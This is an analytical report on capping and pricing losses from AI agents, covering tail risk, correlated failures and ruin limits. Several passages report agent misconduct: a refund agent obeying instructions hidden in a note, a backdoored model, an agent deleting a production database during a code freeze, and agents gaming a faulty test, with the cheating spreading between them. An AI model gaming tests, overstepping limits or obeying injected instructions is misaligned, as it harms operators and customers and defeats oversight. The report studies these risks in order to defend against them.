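| None | 50 agents × 60 refunds × $1,000 × 8 hours | $24m |
| Spending ceiling of $200 per refund | 50 × 60 × $200 × 8 | $4.8m |
| Rate limit of 10 refunds an hour | 50 × 10 × $200 × 8 | $800,000 |
| Isolation in groups of ten | 10 × 10 × $200 × 8 | $160,000 |

Isolation here means the groups share no model, password or software that could make them fail together. The calculation also depends on narrow permissions, because it assumes the agents can only issue refunds. If one of them could also delete customer records, the firm could lose far more than $160,000.

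Limits on each agent may not be enough to protect a company. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company willing to risk $250,000 a day. When a price alert prompted many of them to buy at once, every order was within its agent's limit, but the company exceeded its daily limit by a factor of 2.4 on average. Individual limits were enough with ten agents, but with 1,000 the company exceeded its limit by a factor of 48. Stopping the agents once losses reached the limit worked well only if the company saw the losses immediately. With a delay of a twentieth of a day, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

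Mohammadi's solution is a shared account that the software charges before it allows each order. This kept the company within its limit in all 300 runs. But the software charges only 52% of an order's price, an estimate of the share the company would fail to recover in a bad case. A cap that used no estimates would charge the full price.

The estimate makes the agents more useful. On a mix of refundable and final transactions, the shared account let through 1.8 times as much value as a full-price cap. But the estimate can be wrong. When the event that prompted the orders also cut the average share recovered from 75% to 25%, the company exceeded its limit in 59% of runs, even though the account showed losses within the limit. A full-price cap would not fail this way, as long as no order could cost more than its price.

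### Stress scenarios and prohibitions

A firm can use estimates where it has good data and worst cases where it does not. *R-BED* (Srivastava, November 2026) proposes rules for doing so. It starts from Srivastava and Sah's formula for expected loss, but allows value at risk (VaR) or ES only where the organisation has a defensible loss distribution.

Elsewhere, the organisation describes a severe but plausible scenario, lists its assumptions, and asks whether it could withstand the loss, without having to give the scenario a probability. The scenarios should include the failure of a shared component and, for the most serious harms, a failure of the monitoring itself. An organisation that has not done this for a severe or irreversible harm cannot fully deploy the system, however low the expected loss.

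R-BED also has categorical prohibitions, which an organisation may not trade for any business benefit. In Srivastava's invented example, a refund agent must never complete an unauthorised refund. Instructions hidden in a note lead the agent to attempt an excessive refund in 3 of 20 tests. The organisation adds a check on its server, outside the agent's control, which blocks all 60 attempts to force an excessive refund through. But the organisation still has no evidence from realistic use that the prohibition holds, so it may run only a 30-day pilot on 5% of requests.

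The example also shows that capping losses still requires some probability estimates. Blocking 60 attempts out of 60 is consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%, so the organisation still has to estimate how often the limit will fail. It can at least measure this by attacking the limit on purpose. About 3,000 independent attempts without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the limit fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. Choosing a "plausible" scenario also requires a rough judgment about likelihood, and an organisation will not set a cap for a disaster it has not thought of.

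R-BED is still an untested specification. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses about its benefits, including that it would block deployments experts consider unjustified without blocking many they support.

### Contractual and technical caps

A contractual cap limits what one party has to pay, while a technical cap limits the damage itself. Gen Re's sub-limit is contractual. If the backdoor cost each of the 4,000 customers $2m, the total damage would be $8bn, of which the insurer would pay $400m and the customers would bear the other $7.6bn. If the insurer excluded AI losses altogether, the customers would bear the whole $8bn. A contractual cap may therefore be enough to keep a firm solvent, but its customers need a technical cap. Because insurance doesn't reduce the total damage, R-BED does not let an organisation count it as a reduction in harm.

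Telling an agent about a limit does not enforce it. In July 2025, an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, after acknowledging an instruction not to touch the live system. Nothing in the software enforced the freeze, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026). The paper also describes a similar defect in the software built for it, where everything an operator could inspect looked correct. Asking which test would fail without the enforcement would have revealed the defect.

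Knight Capital's $2m limit on stray trades existed only in writing, and the firm's unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. The SEC penalised Knight under a rule that requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders above preset capital limits, so even the law at the time required more than a written limit.

### Losses that a cap can miss

Gen Re's $400m figure depends on a map of which customers use which suppliers. If another 3,000 customers used a different assistant built on the same poisoned model, the insurer could owe $700m. Gen Re acknowledges this and calculates that, without any map, the sub-limit would still cap the loss from one event at $1bn, or about 667% of premium. Similarly, a firm that is unsure whether its groups of refund agents are isolated should plan for a loss of $800,000 instead of $160,000. These figures are for a single event, and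 two attacks in one year, each affecting 4,000 customers, would cost the insurer 533% of premium.

Some harms also have no fixed maximum. A refund cannot cost more than its amount, but a single email can reveal a trade secret, and limiting the number of emails does not limit the damage one email can do. The firm can limit how many customer records an agent reads, but it would have to estimate the damage per record to convert this into a dollar limit. Mohammadi suggests that firms may need separate budgets for harms that are hard to compare, such as lost money, exposed data and downtime. They would still have to decide how much of each to accept.

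A firm setting a cap also needs to know how much useful work is worth giving up for safety. The safest cap is zero, which means using no agents at all. Chen had to count the cost of refusing legitimate requests in the refund simulation, because otherwise the software would have scored best by blocking everything. With no controls, the average loss was $302. A budget of 100 cut it to $13 but released only 20% of the agents' authority, while a budget of 400 cut it to $52 and released 63%. The budgets were for tolls on risky actions, but a firm choosing a cap faces the same trade-off and has to compare the losses with the value of the work.

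### Setting the cap from reserves

A defender of caps can reply that the firm's reserve should determine the limit, as insurance law already does for insurers. The New York State Senate's *Limitation of risk, in general* (2014) generally bars an insurer from exposing itself to a loss on any one risk of more than 10% of its surplus, the money it holds beyond what it owes. If the same rule applied to a firm with $25m in reserve, it could not let any single failure cost more than $2.5m, so isolated backups that capped the cost of losing customer records at $10m would not be enough.

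Setting the cap from reserves brings back the probability of ruin in a worst-case form. Let u be the reserve and L the loss, and suppose the firm knows the largest possible loss but nothing about how likely any loss is. Across all the distributions that it cannot rule out, the highest probability of ruin is:

max P(L > u) = 0 if the largest possible loss is at most u, and 1 otherwise

If the largest possible loss exceeds a firm's reserve, the highest probability of ruin across the possible distributions is 1, because one of them makes that loss certain. A firm therefore has to cap its losses at its reserve if it wants to keep its probability of ruin below 50%, or any other level short of 100%, whatever the distribution. For a firm that knows nothing about probabilities, the ruin target is this exposure cap.

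Few firms know nothing about how likely a loss is, and acting as if they did can be expensive. Suppose the firm could keep the damage from a loss of records below $2.5m only by withdrawing its agents from work that earns $5m a year. This would prevent up to $97.5m of damage, so the expected savings would exceed the lost earnings only if the records would otherwise be lost more than about once in 20 years. If the firm kept the agents working because it thought such a loss was much rarer, it would be relying on a probability estimate.

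The size of the cap also determines how many failures the firm can survive. A $25m reserve covers two losses of $10m or ten of $2.5m. To choose between these caps, the firm has to judge how many failures could occur before it refills the reserve, and whether one fault could cause several at once.

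## How heavy the tail of agent losses is, and whether agents fail together

Nobody has yet measured how quickly losses from AI agents become rarer as they get larger, or how often a single fault makes many agents fail together. Both affect how many failures a firm should prepare for and how large the worst could be. The nearest evidence comes from incident reports, tests of language models and cyber insurance claims.

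### How much of the average lies in the tail

The tail index a measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. In a Pareto distribution, the simplest heavy-tailed one, the chance of a loss above x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest loss. The earlier heavy-tailed examples had an index of 2, so losses ten times larger were 100 times rarer. If a is 1.1, they are only about 13 times rarer.

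The loss that a firm has a probability u of exceeding is then m × u^(−1/a). Integrating this from u = 0 to q gives the part of the expected loss that comes from the worst fraction q of losses. Dividing by the same integral from 0 to 1 gives the share:

share of expected loss = q^(1 − 1/a)

The table's last column shows how much of its expected loss a firm would remove by capping every loss at 100 times the smallest, for example at $100,000 if the smallest is $1,000.

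| Tail index | Share from worst 1% of losses | Share from worst 0.1% | Share removed by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 32% | 33% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 53% | 57% |

At a tail index of 2, a firm minimising expected harm would pay very little for the cap, even if it could prevent ruin. At an index of 1.1, the cap removes more than half of the expected loss, so the firm would want it nearly as much as one trying to avoid ruin. The choice of target therefore matters less when the tail is very heavy, provided the firm knows how heavy it is.

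The firm's own average is a poor guide to this because it is usually below the true mean. Suppose the tail index is 1.1 and the firm has recorded 1,000 losses. There is a 37% chance that the record contains none of the worst 0.1% of losses, and the average loss across such records is only about 47% of the true mean. Records that contain a huge loss can have averages far above the true mean, so the errors cancel out across many firms, but each firm has only one record. For a tail index a between 1 and 2, the chance that a record's average is too low approaches 1/a as the record gets longer, which is 67% at a = 1.5 and 91% at a = 1.1.

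If the tail index is 1 or below, the mean loss is infinite, so a firm cannot use expected loss to compare safeguards. A safeguard that halves the number of failures and one that prevents nine in ten both leave the expected loss infinite. Actual losses are bounded, because an agent cannot destroy more than exists, so the true mean is finite. But the firm's estimate of it depends mostly on the largest loss the firm thinks is possible.

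### How much data a firm would need

In the two-failure example, the firm assumed that its agents destroy customer records once in 100 million actions. Observing n actions without this failure shows only that its rate is below about 3/n, so the firm would need 300 million such actions to show that the rate is no higher than it assumed. At 1 million actions a year, this would take 300 years.

A thousand similar firms could pool records of 300 million actions in under four months, but the agents might have changed by then. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in their report on insuring AI agents, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. They expect models based on past losses to lag behind.

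The tail index is also hard to estimate, because only the largest losses provide much information about it. An estimate of ξ = 1/a from n losses above a high threshold has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√n, according to the standard formula that Zhou (2026) uses in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*.

If a firm had 100 such losses and estimated a tail index of 1.1, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.9. The expected loss is infinite at the low end of that range, while at the high end the worst 1% of losses accounts for only about 12% of the expected loss. An analyst would need about 9,600 large losses from each distribution to have an 80% chance of telling an index of 1.1 from one of 1.2.

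Zhou also showed how easily an analyst can find a heavy tail that does not exist. Four language models each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier gave each completion a toxicity score between 0 and 1. A standard analysis implied heavy tails, with indices between about 0.8 and 1.1, although scores capped at 1 cannot have heavy tails. When Zhou converted the scores to a scale without an upper limit, the heavy tails disappeared. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs had seemed to make its tail much heavier, but the difference was 30 times smaller with 30,000 prompts.

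A firm that lacks data can borrow a distribution from a similar process, as Perrier (2025) suggests in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*. For an AI system that picks goods in a warehouse, the firm could start with records from older picking machines and add a small probability of an extreme failure with a heavy-tailed cost. Experts would choose that probability and the shape of the tail, and the firm would revise both as its own records grew.

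The tail index the experts choose can change the expected cost from extreme incidents severalfold. Suppose 1 incident in 10,000 is extreme and costs at least $100,000. With a tail index of 1.5, extreme incidents cost $300,000 on average and add $30 to the expected cost of an incident. With an index of 1.1, the average is $1.1m and the addition is $110. Perrier's method makes such guesses explicit, so the firm can at least check whether its decision depends on them.

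### Incidents, errors and cyber claims

Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: entries in the public AI Incident Database, lawsuits over generative AI, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about misuse and harmful content, counted separately. Their usage index combines numbers of users, messages sent, text processed and business spending on model access. From 2023 to 2025, incidents nearly quadrupled while usage grew about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

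The decline does not depend on any one source. When Trout and colleagues left out one or two of the series, the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 combinations. But they had only three yearly figures, and some series had no data for 2023. The incident index also counts harm that companies prevented, the usage index mostly reflects consumers, and firms have reasons to hide their agents' failures. Trout and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence of the trend's direction, not its size. Even if the estimate is right, a firm whose usage grew as fast as the usage index would have had nearly four times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023.

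The same report argues that the largest losses are rising, but supports this mainly with individual cases. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that had allegedly cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families were filing wrongful-death suits over chatbots.

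Such cases cannot show that the tail has become heavier, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents even if the distribution stays the same. For a Pareto distribution, it grows roughly as n^(1/a), where n is the number of incidents and a is the tail index. Four times as many incidents would typically make the largest loss twice as large at a tail index of 2, and 3.5 times as large at 1.1. The increase from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is much larger. But these cases attracted attention, and in the first two the AI system gave false information rather than acting on anyone's behalf.

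Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, measured the severity of language models' errors as well as their frequency. Wang put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and AI judges scored the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). Wang described each model's errors with a slope, b, borrowed from the study of earthquakes. Errors become 10^b times rarer with each further point of severity.

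DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, so a firm that compared only error rates would miss how differently their errors were spread across severity levels. Each further point of severity made errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek (a slope of 0.66) and 13 times rarer for Ministral (a slope of 1.12).

For 17 of the 21 models, the frequency of severe errors fell more slowly with increasing severity than an exponential distribution would predict, although no model followed a pure power law. The tail index of the losses is still unknown because nobody knows how much damage each point of severity represents. If each point multiplied the damage by ten, and the pattern continued beyond the top of the scale, the tail index would equal the slope b, which ranged from 0.57 to 1.31 across the models. The mean loss would then be infinite for some models and finite for others.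 If each point only tripled the damage, the index would range from 1.2 to 2.7, and every mean would be finite.

Wang also tested whether errors on easy questions could predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models somewhat better than chance, but they were too low for 17 models and within a factor of 1.5 for only four. A firm that extrapolates from its agents' minor mistakes on routine work could underestimate severe failures in the same way. The slopes are also sensitive to the choice of scale, since the ranking of the models changed greatly when Wang used one with fewer levels.

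Cyber insurance offers better records of losses that hit many firms at once. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search claims from 2020 to 2024 for events with at least two victims. They found more than 150, including the CrowdStrike outage. The claims did not show the full economic damage, so the researchers measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from that year. Events ten times larger were about 5.5 times rarer, which implies a tail index of 0.74.

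If dollar losses followed the same pattern without limit, their mean would be infinite. If they were capped, the mean would depend heavily on the cap. For incidents that each cost at least $10,000, with a tail index of 0.74, the mean is about $200,000 if losses are capped at $10m, about $390,000 at $100m, and about $740,000 at $1bn. A firm could not find the mean by averaging its past losses, but it could lower the cap by restricting what its agents can do.

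Henderson and colleagues did not establish that the mean is infinite. A lognormal distribution and a power law with a cutoff, which both have finite means, fitted the data slightly but not significantly better. The number of victims is also only a rough guide to cost. The CrowdStrike outage was the costliest event in the data, at an estimated $1.7bn, but ranked third by victims.

Their forecasts of larger events are very uncertain. They estimate that an event 100 times larger than the largest in the data would occur about once in 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. They consider this reassuring because insurers have already coped with natural disasters that were as costly. The largest events may also be rarer than a power law predicts because people react while an attack is spreading. During NotPetya, for example, companies that had not yet been infected shut down their computers.

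The index of 0.74 describes the number of victims across the whole market, so it matters most to insurers and to companies that supply models to thousands of firms. An affected firm loses only what its own systems are worth to it and its customers, however many other firms are affected.

None of these sources records losses caused by agents. Tests of agents themselves often measure behaviour but not the losses that result from it. For example, the public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 shows how often agents cheat on tasks, but not how much damage the cheating does.

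### Forecasting failures before they happen

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduced the method that Schwarzer and Niekum later tested, which forecasts a model's worst failures from its highest risk scores. Because a model can answer the same request in different ways, a request that usually produces a safe answer may produce a harmful one with some small probability p. Jones and colleagues estimate p for each request in a test set and convert it to the score −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.

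They then take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of how rare it is. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, these points often lie near a straight line. Extending the line forecasts the score of the worst request in a much larger set.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a distribution to all the scores.

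These tests drew the small and large sets from the same source, but a small set can still miss rare kinds of request. In an example from Schwarzer and Niekum, one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to fail, so a test set of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, while 10 billion uses will include about 100. A line fitted to the test set then describes only the more common prompts. In one case that Schwarzer and Niekum chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

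*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Testing each request only once also misses most of the risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when researchers sampled one answer to each, but to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

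*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) estimates more directly how often a model will misbehave, by simulating its use. In six of nine categories of forbidden content, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's actual rates better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did. However, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous rate would continue. That assumption only works for behaviour that has already occurred often enough to measure, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of a disaster that has never happened.

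For an oversight budget, these methods are more useful for finding dangerous requests than for setting a reserve. A firm can still use a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten to judge which of two agents needs more review. But if the estimated annual chance of a $100m loss is 1%, a tenfold error in either direction means the expected loss could be anywhere from $100,000 to $10m a year.

### How a shared fault changes the risk

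Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $1m loss. The firm could survive nine such losses in a year but not ten. The table shows what happens as more of each agent's risk comes from a single fault that would make all 1,000 fail together.

| Share of each agent's risk from the common fault | Expected loss per year | Chance of at least ten losses in a year |
|---|---|---|
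| None | $1m | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | $1m | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | $1m | About 1 in 10,000 |
| All | $1m | 1 in 1,000 |

The expected loss and the largest possible loss ($1bn) are the same in every row, but the expected shortfall (ES) differs. The 99% ES is about $4.4m if the agents fail independently and $100m if they always fail together.

A shared fault that accounts for only 1% of each agent's risk makes ruin about 100 times more likely. The fault would occur once in 100,000 years and ordinary failures about once a year, one agent at a time, so the firm's records would look the same as if its agents were fully independent. The firm has to examine what the agents share to find out whether they are independent.

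Agents at different firms often share a model. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If each firm used one provider, two firms chosen at random would have at least a 21% chance of sharing one of these three. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after a week because it had made the model too eager to please. Every application that used the updated model would have changed at the same time.

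Agents can share other weaknesses. Three companies provide about 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's agent software that exposed customer data for every agent built with it. An attack that works on many models, or malicious text that one agent passes to another, could affect agents from different providers. A court ruling that expands liability could raise the cost of past failures at thousands of firms at once.

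Trout and colleagues also give reasons why these links may be weaker than they look. Providers offer several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers keep a backup from another provider. Companies often fix vulnerabilities quickly. At the time of the report, attacks that could affect nearly all agents existed only as demonstrations and had not caused a major loss.

However, a backup protects much better against an outage than against bad decisions. Software can switch to another model automatically when one stops responding, but if the model keeps responding and makes plausible mistakes, nothing triggers the switch until someone notices them.

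### How misconduct spreads between agents

Agents can also fail together because they copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass that test only by writing code to fool it, which its instructions forbade.

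When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents saw a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the other agents cheated. Three rounds later, the figure was 30% when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

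Cheating still spread among the agents when a reviewer caught it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. A firm that reviews its agents' work may therefore also need to hide rejected work from other agents. The results also suggest that a failure rate measured on single agents can be far too low for a team.

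Cheating did not always spread. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when their networks moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a firm should test its own agents in its own setting. All of Vaid's tasks involved programming. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results show how misconduct can spread but not how often it starts.

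Agents have also acted together outside such experiments. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company in July 2026.

### When spreading the risk makes it worse

A common response to shared faults is to divide the work among several models. This usually makes the firm's total loss more predictable if losses have a finite mean and the models fail independently, but it can make the total less predictable if the mean is infinite.

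In *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) compared bearing one Pareto loss in full with bearing a share of each of several, where the shares add up to one but need not be equal. They proved that if the losses are independent and have the same tail index of 1 or below, the combined loss is at least as likely as the single loss to exceed any given threshold. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should therefore choose the single loss, whatever their attitude to risk.

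A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a firm divides its work equally among n models, so that each failure costs 1/n as much as it would if one model did everything. The total exceeds a high threshold x mainly when one model has a failure that would have cost more than nx at full size. With the smallest loss as the unit of money, the chance of this for each model is (nx)^(−a). There are n models, so the chance for the firm is about

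n × (nx)^(−a) = n^(1 − a) × x^(−a)

With a single model, the chance of a loss above a large x is x^(−a), where a is the tail index. Dividing the work among n models multiplies that chance by n^(1 − a). With ten models, a very large loss becomes a tenth as likely if the index is 2, but only about 20% less likely if it is 1.1. If the index is 0.74, such a loss becomes 1.8 times as likely, because ten chances of an extreme failure outweigh the smaller loss from each.

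Mathematicians already knew of special cases. According to *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025), a proof for two losses with an index of 1/2 dates from 2002, and later work covers some losses that are dependent or follow different distributions. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) calls the effect a "diversification penalty" and confirms that it reverses for independent, identically distributed losses with a finite mean.

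No firm can face an infinite mean loss, but a limit on losses does not always remove the penalty for dividing the work. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) explains that the result still holds when the limit applies to the total loss. If bankruptcy limits the total that a firm's owners can lose, dividing the work could therefore still make them worse off. The result may not hold when each loss is limited separately.

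A firm can set such limits through its agents' permissions. If it divides its work among ten independent models and caps the yearly loss from each at $1m, it can lose $10m in a year only if all ten reach their caps. If one model does all the work with a cap of $10m, a single failure could cost the firm $10m.

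## Whether an irreversible loss can be priced like any other

A firm that knew exactly how heavy the tail of its loss distribution was would still have to decide how much avoiding ruin is worth. People who want a special rule for ruin often argue that an irreversible catastrophe cannot have a price. They conflate three claims: that the loss is large, that it is permanent, and that nobody knows its probability.

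A loss can be large, permanent or of unknown probability, and it can have any one of these features without the others. An outage that costs a firm $20m of its $25m reserve is large, but the firm can rebuild the reserve. An email that reveals one customer's address is permanent but small. A new agent's rate of formatting mistakes is unknown in its first week, but the mistakes are trivial and easy to correct. The size of a loss is a reason to count it at more than its dollar value. Permanence is a reason to pay for delay or for a way to undo the action, and an unknown probability is a reason to distrust the whole expected-harm calculation.

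### Giving ruin its full cost

Someone who wants to minimise expected harm can agree that counting only dollars is a mistake. Under expected utility theory, a decision-maker assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it is overall, and picks the option with the highest average utility. Losing $100m can then be far more than 100 times as bad as losing $1m, because the larger loss might close the firm, ending its future profits, its employees' jobs and the service its customers rely on.

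In the two-failure example, the isolated backups (safeguard Y) leave the firm $50,000 a year worse off on average but remove nearly all of a 1% annual chance of ruin. If R is the cost of ruin beyond the direct loss of $100m, the backups pay for themselves when

0.01 × R > $50,000, or R > $5m

In the earlier comparison, the backups are a better choice than the second check on refunds (safeguard X) only if R is above $25m.

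A firm can estimate part of R from its own prospects. If it would otherwise earn $3m a year indefinitely, and its owners discount future profits at 10% a year, those profits are worth $30m today and it should buy the backups. At $2m a year, they are worth $20m and it should buy the refund check, unless ruin would cost employees and others at least another $5m. These calculations include all $100m of direct damage, even the part a bankrupt firm would never pay.

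The extra cost can also rise gradually with the size of the loss, rather than all at once when the loss reaches the reserve. A firm that expects lenders and customers to leave gradually, as Knight Capital's did, can add a little to the cost of a $15m loss and more to the cost of a $20m one. On this view, assigning ruin a high cost is enough, and it doesn't need a separate rule.

### Objections to a fixed limit

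An absolute limit on the probability of ruin conflicts with continuity, one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility in the 1940s. Suppose a firm prefers option A to B, and B to C. Continuity requires that the firm still prefer A to B when A carries a small enough added chance of C.

Suppose two deployments, A and B, each carry exactly a 1% chance of ruin, which is the firm's limit, and A earns $10m a year more. If A's chance of ruin rises by one in a trillion, A breaks the limit, and the firm has to choose B and give up the $10m. That makes sense only if avoiding ruin is worth at least 10 million trillion dollars. Roy's safety-first rule, which minimises the chance of disaster whatever the cost, has this problem at every level of risk.

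The same firm would reject a deployment with a 1.01% chance of ruin however much it earned. At 0.99%, the firm would pay to reduce the chance further only to prevent direct losses. Under a limit, it also makes no difference how far a loss exceeds the reserve, which is why the firm can end up choosing a $1bn risk over a $30m one.

Safety engineers have had a similar argument about accidents that kill many people. They describe a system with an FN curve, where F(n) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least n people. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains that the curve should in principle stay below a fixed limit line. If the line is 1/n, accidents that kill ten or more people may happen at most once in ten years, and those that kill 100 or more at most once in a century.

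Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that such limits can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Whether a system passes depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the line. A system whose only kind of accident kills ten people once every ten years just meets the 1/n limit and kills an average of one person a year. A system that touches the line at every size up to 1,000 deaths also passes, but kills about 7.5 people a year. If the first system's accidents became 10% more frequent, it would fail, despite killing far fewer people than the second.

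Evans and Verlander also argued that the limits are inconsistent, because the verdict can depend on how someone groups the systems. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with two systems. One has an accident that kills ten people once in ten years, and the other has an accident that kills 100 people once in a century. The limit for each system is 1/n accidents a year that kill at least n people. Each system just meets it, so together they should just meet a limit of 2/n. But accidents that kill at least ten people happen 0.11 times a year across the two systems, which is 55% of the 0.2 that the combined limit allows. For accidents that kill at least 100 people, the figure is 50%. The operator could therefore let every accident become 80% more frequent and still meet the combined limit.

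Evans and Verlander recommended minimising expected disutility instead, meaning the average harm from accidents. These averages add up to the same total however the systems are grouped.

The result of applying a limit on ruin also depends on how the firm groups its agents. Suppose two departments each run agents with an independent 10% chance a year of losing $15m, and the firm has $25m in reserve. Neither department could ruin the firm alone, so each would pass any limit if the firm assessed it separately. Together they have a 1% chance a year of ruining it. A limit on ruin therefore makes sense only if it covers everything that draws on the same reserve.

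### Why a firm might keep a limit anyway

A limit can be a useful management rule even if it misrepresents how much worse one outcome is than another. Under a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, driving at 69 is legal and driving at 71 is not, although the two are almost equally dangerous. Few people think drivers should therefore be allowed to weigh the risks and benefits of speeding for themselves.

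The main advantage of a limit on the probability of ruin is that it is harder to manipulate than a price on ruin. In the example, reducing the assumed cost of ruin from $30m to $20m changes the best purchase from the backups to the refund check, and the firm could not tell from its records which figure was right. A manager who wants to save money on backups has a reason to prefer $20m. If the board has already set the limit, arguing for the lower figure no longer helps the manager.

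The manager can still argue about the probability, and this may matter more. If the firm has a probability p of losing its customer records each year without backups, the backups save p × ($90m + R) a year on average. The table shows how high R must be for the firm to buy them.

| Customer records lost | Backups pay for themselves if R is above | Backups beat the refund check if R is above |
|---|---|---|
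| Once in 50 years | Any value | Any value |
| Once in 100 years | $5m | $25m |
| Once in 200 years | $100m | $140m |
| Once in 500 years | $385m | $485m |
| Once in 1,000 years | $860m | $1.06bn |

If a firm without backups estimates that ruin will happen once in 200 years instead of once in 100, ruin must cost $140m instead of $25m before the backups beat the refund check. The new estimate also puts the firm within a 0.5% limit on the annual probability of ruin without buying backups. A limit on probability therefore prevents a firm from manipulating the cost of ruin, but not the estimate of how likely it is. An exposure cap prevents both, if the firm can work out its largest possible loss.

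Defenders of limits also argue that nobody can state the cost of ruin. This is only partly true of a company, because its share price or an offer to buy it shows roughly what the owners would lose. It is much closer to true of a hospital or public agency with no owners and no obvious replacement. Even there, the people in charge may be able to say that the cost is above $25m, which is enough to choose between the two safeguards in the example.

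### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Risk-weighted theories take a middle position. They allow trade-offs at every level of risk but can give a bad outcome more weight than its probability.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses two coin flips to show what expected utility leaves out. One wins 10 or loses 1, and the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The payoffs are in units of utility, so they already reflect how much each gain or loss matters. Both bets average 4.5, so expected utility theory treats them as equally good, but nearly everyone would see a difference.

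The economist Maurice Allais posed a well-known problem in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1m to a bet with an 89% chance of $1m, a 10% chance of $5m and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5m to an 11% chance of $1m. Both choices are about whether to exchange an 11% chance of $1m for a 10% chance of $5m. People refuse the exchange when they would otherwise be certain of $1m, and accept it when they will probably get nothing either way. No assignment of utilities to the amounts of money fits both choices.

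These choices show how people behave but are weaker evidence of how a firm should behave. The philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that such preferences can be rational. In Buchak's theory, a function r converts the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome into a weight. If r(p) = p², a firm with a 99% chance of avoiding disaster gives that outcome a weight of 0.99², or 98.01%, which leaves 1.99% for the disaster. This is the same as judging each option by the worse of two independent years.

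In the two-failure example, choosing the backups over the refund check costs the firm an extra $1.15m in an ordinary year but prevents $90m of damage if it loses its records. The backups are the better choice if the disaster's weight is above 1.15/90, or about 1.28%. A firm with r(p) = p² would therefore buy them even if ruin cost nothing beyond the direct $100m.

This avoids most of the problems with a fixed limit. A 0.99% chance of disaster gets a weight of 1.97% and a 1.01% chance gets 2.01%, so the firm treats them almost alike. A one-in-a-trillion chance is weighted as two in a trillion, which is too little to outweigh a large benefit. Every dollar lost beyond the reserve still counts. Expected shortfall is an extreme member of the same family, because it gives weight only to the worst years.

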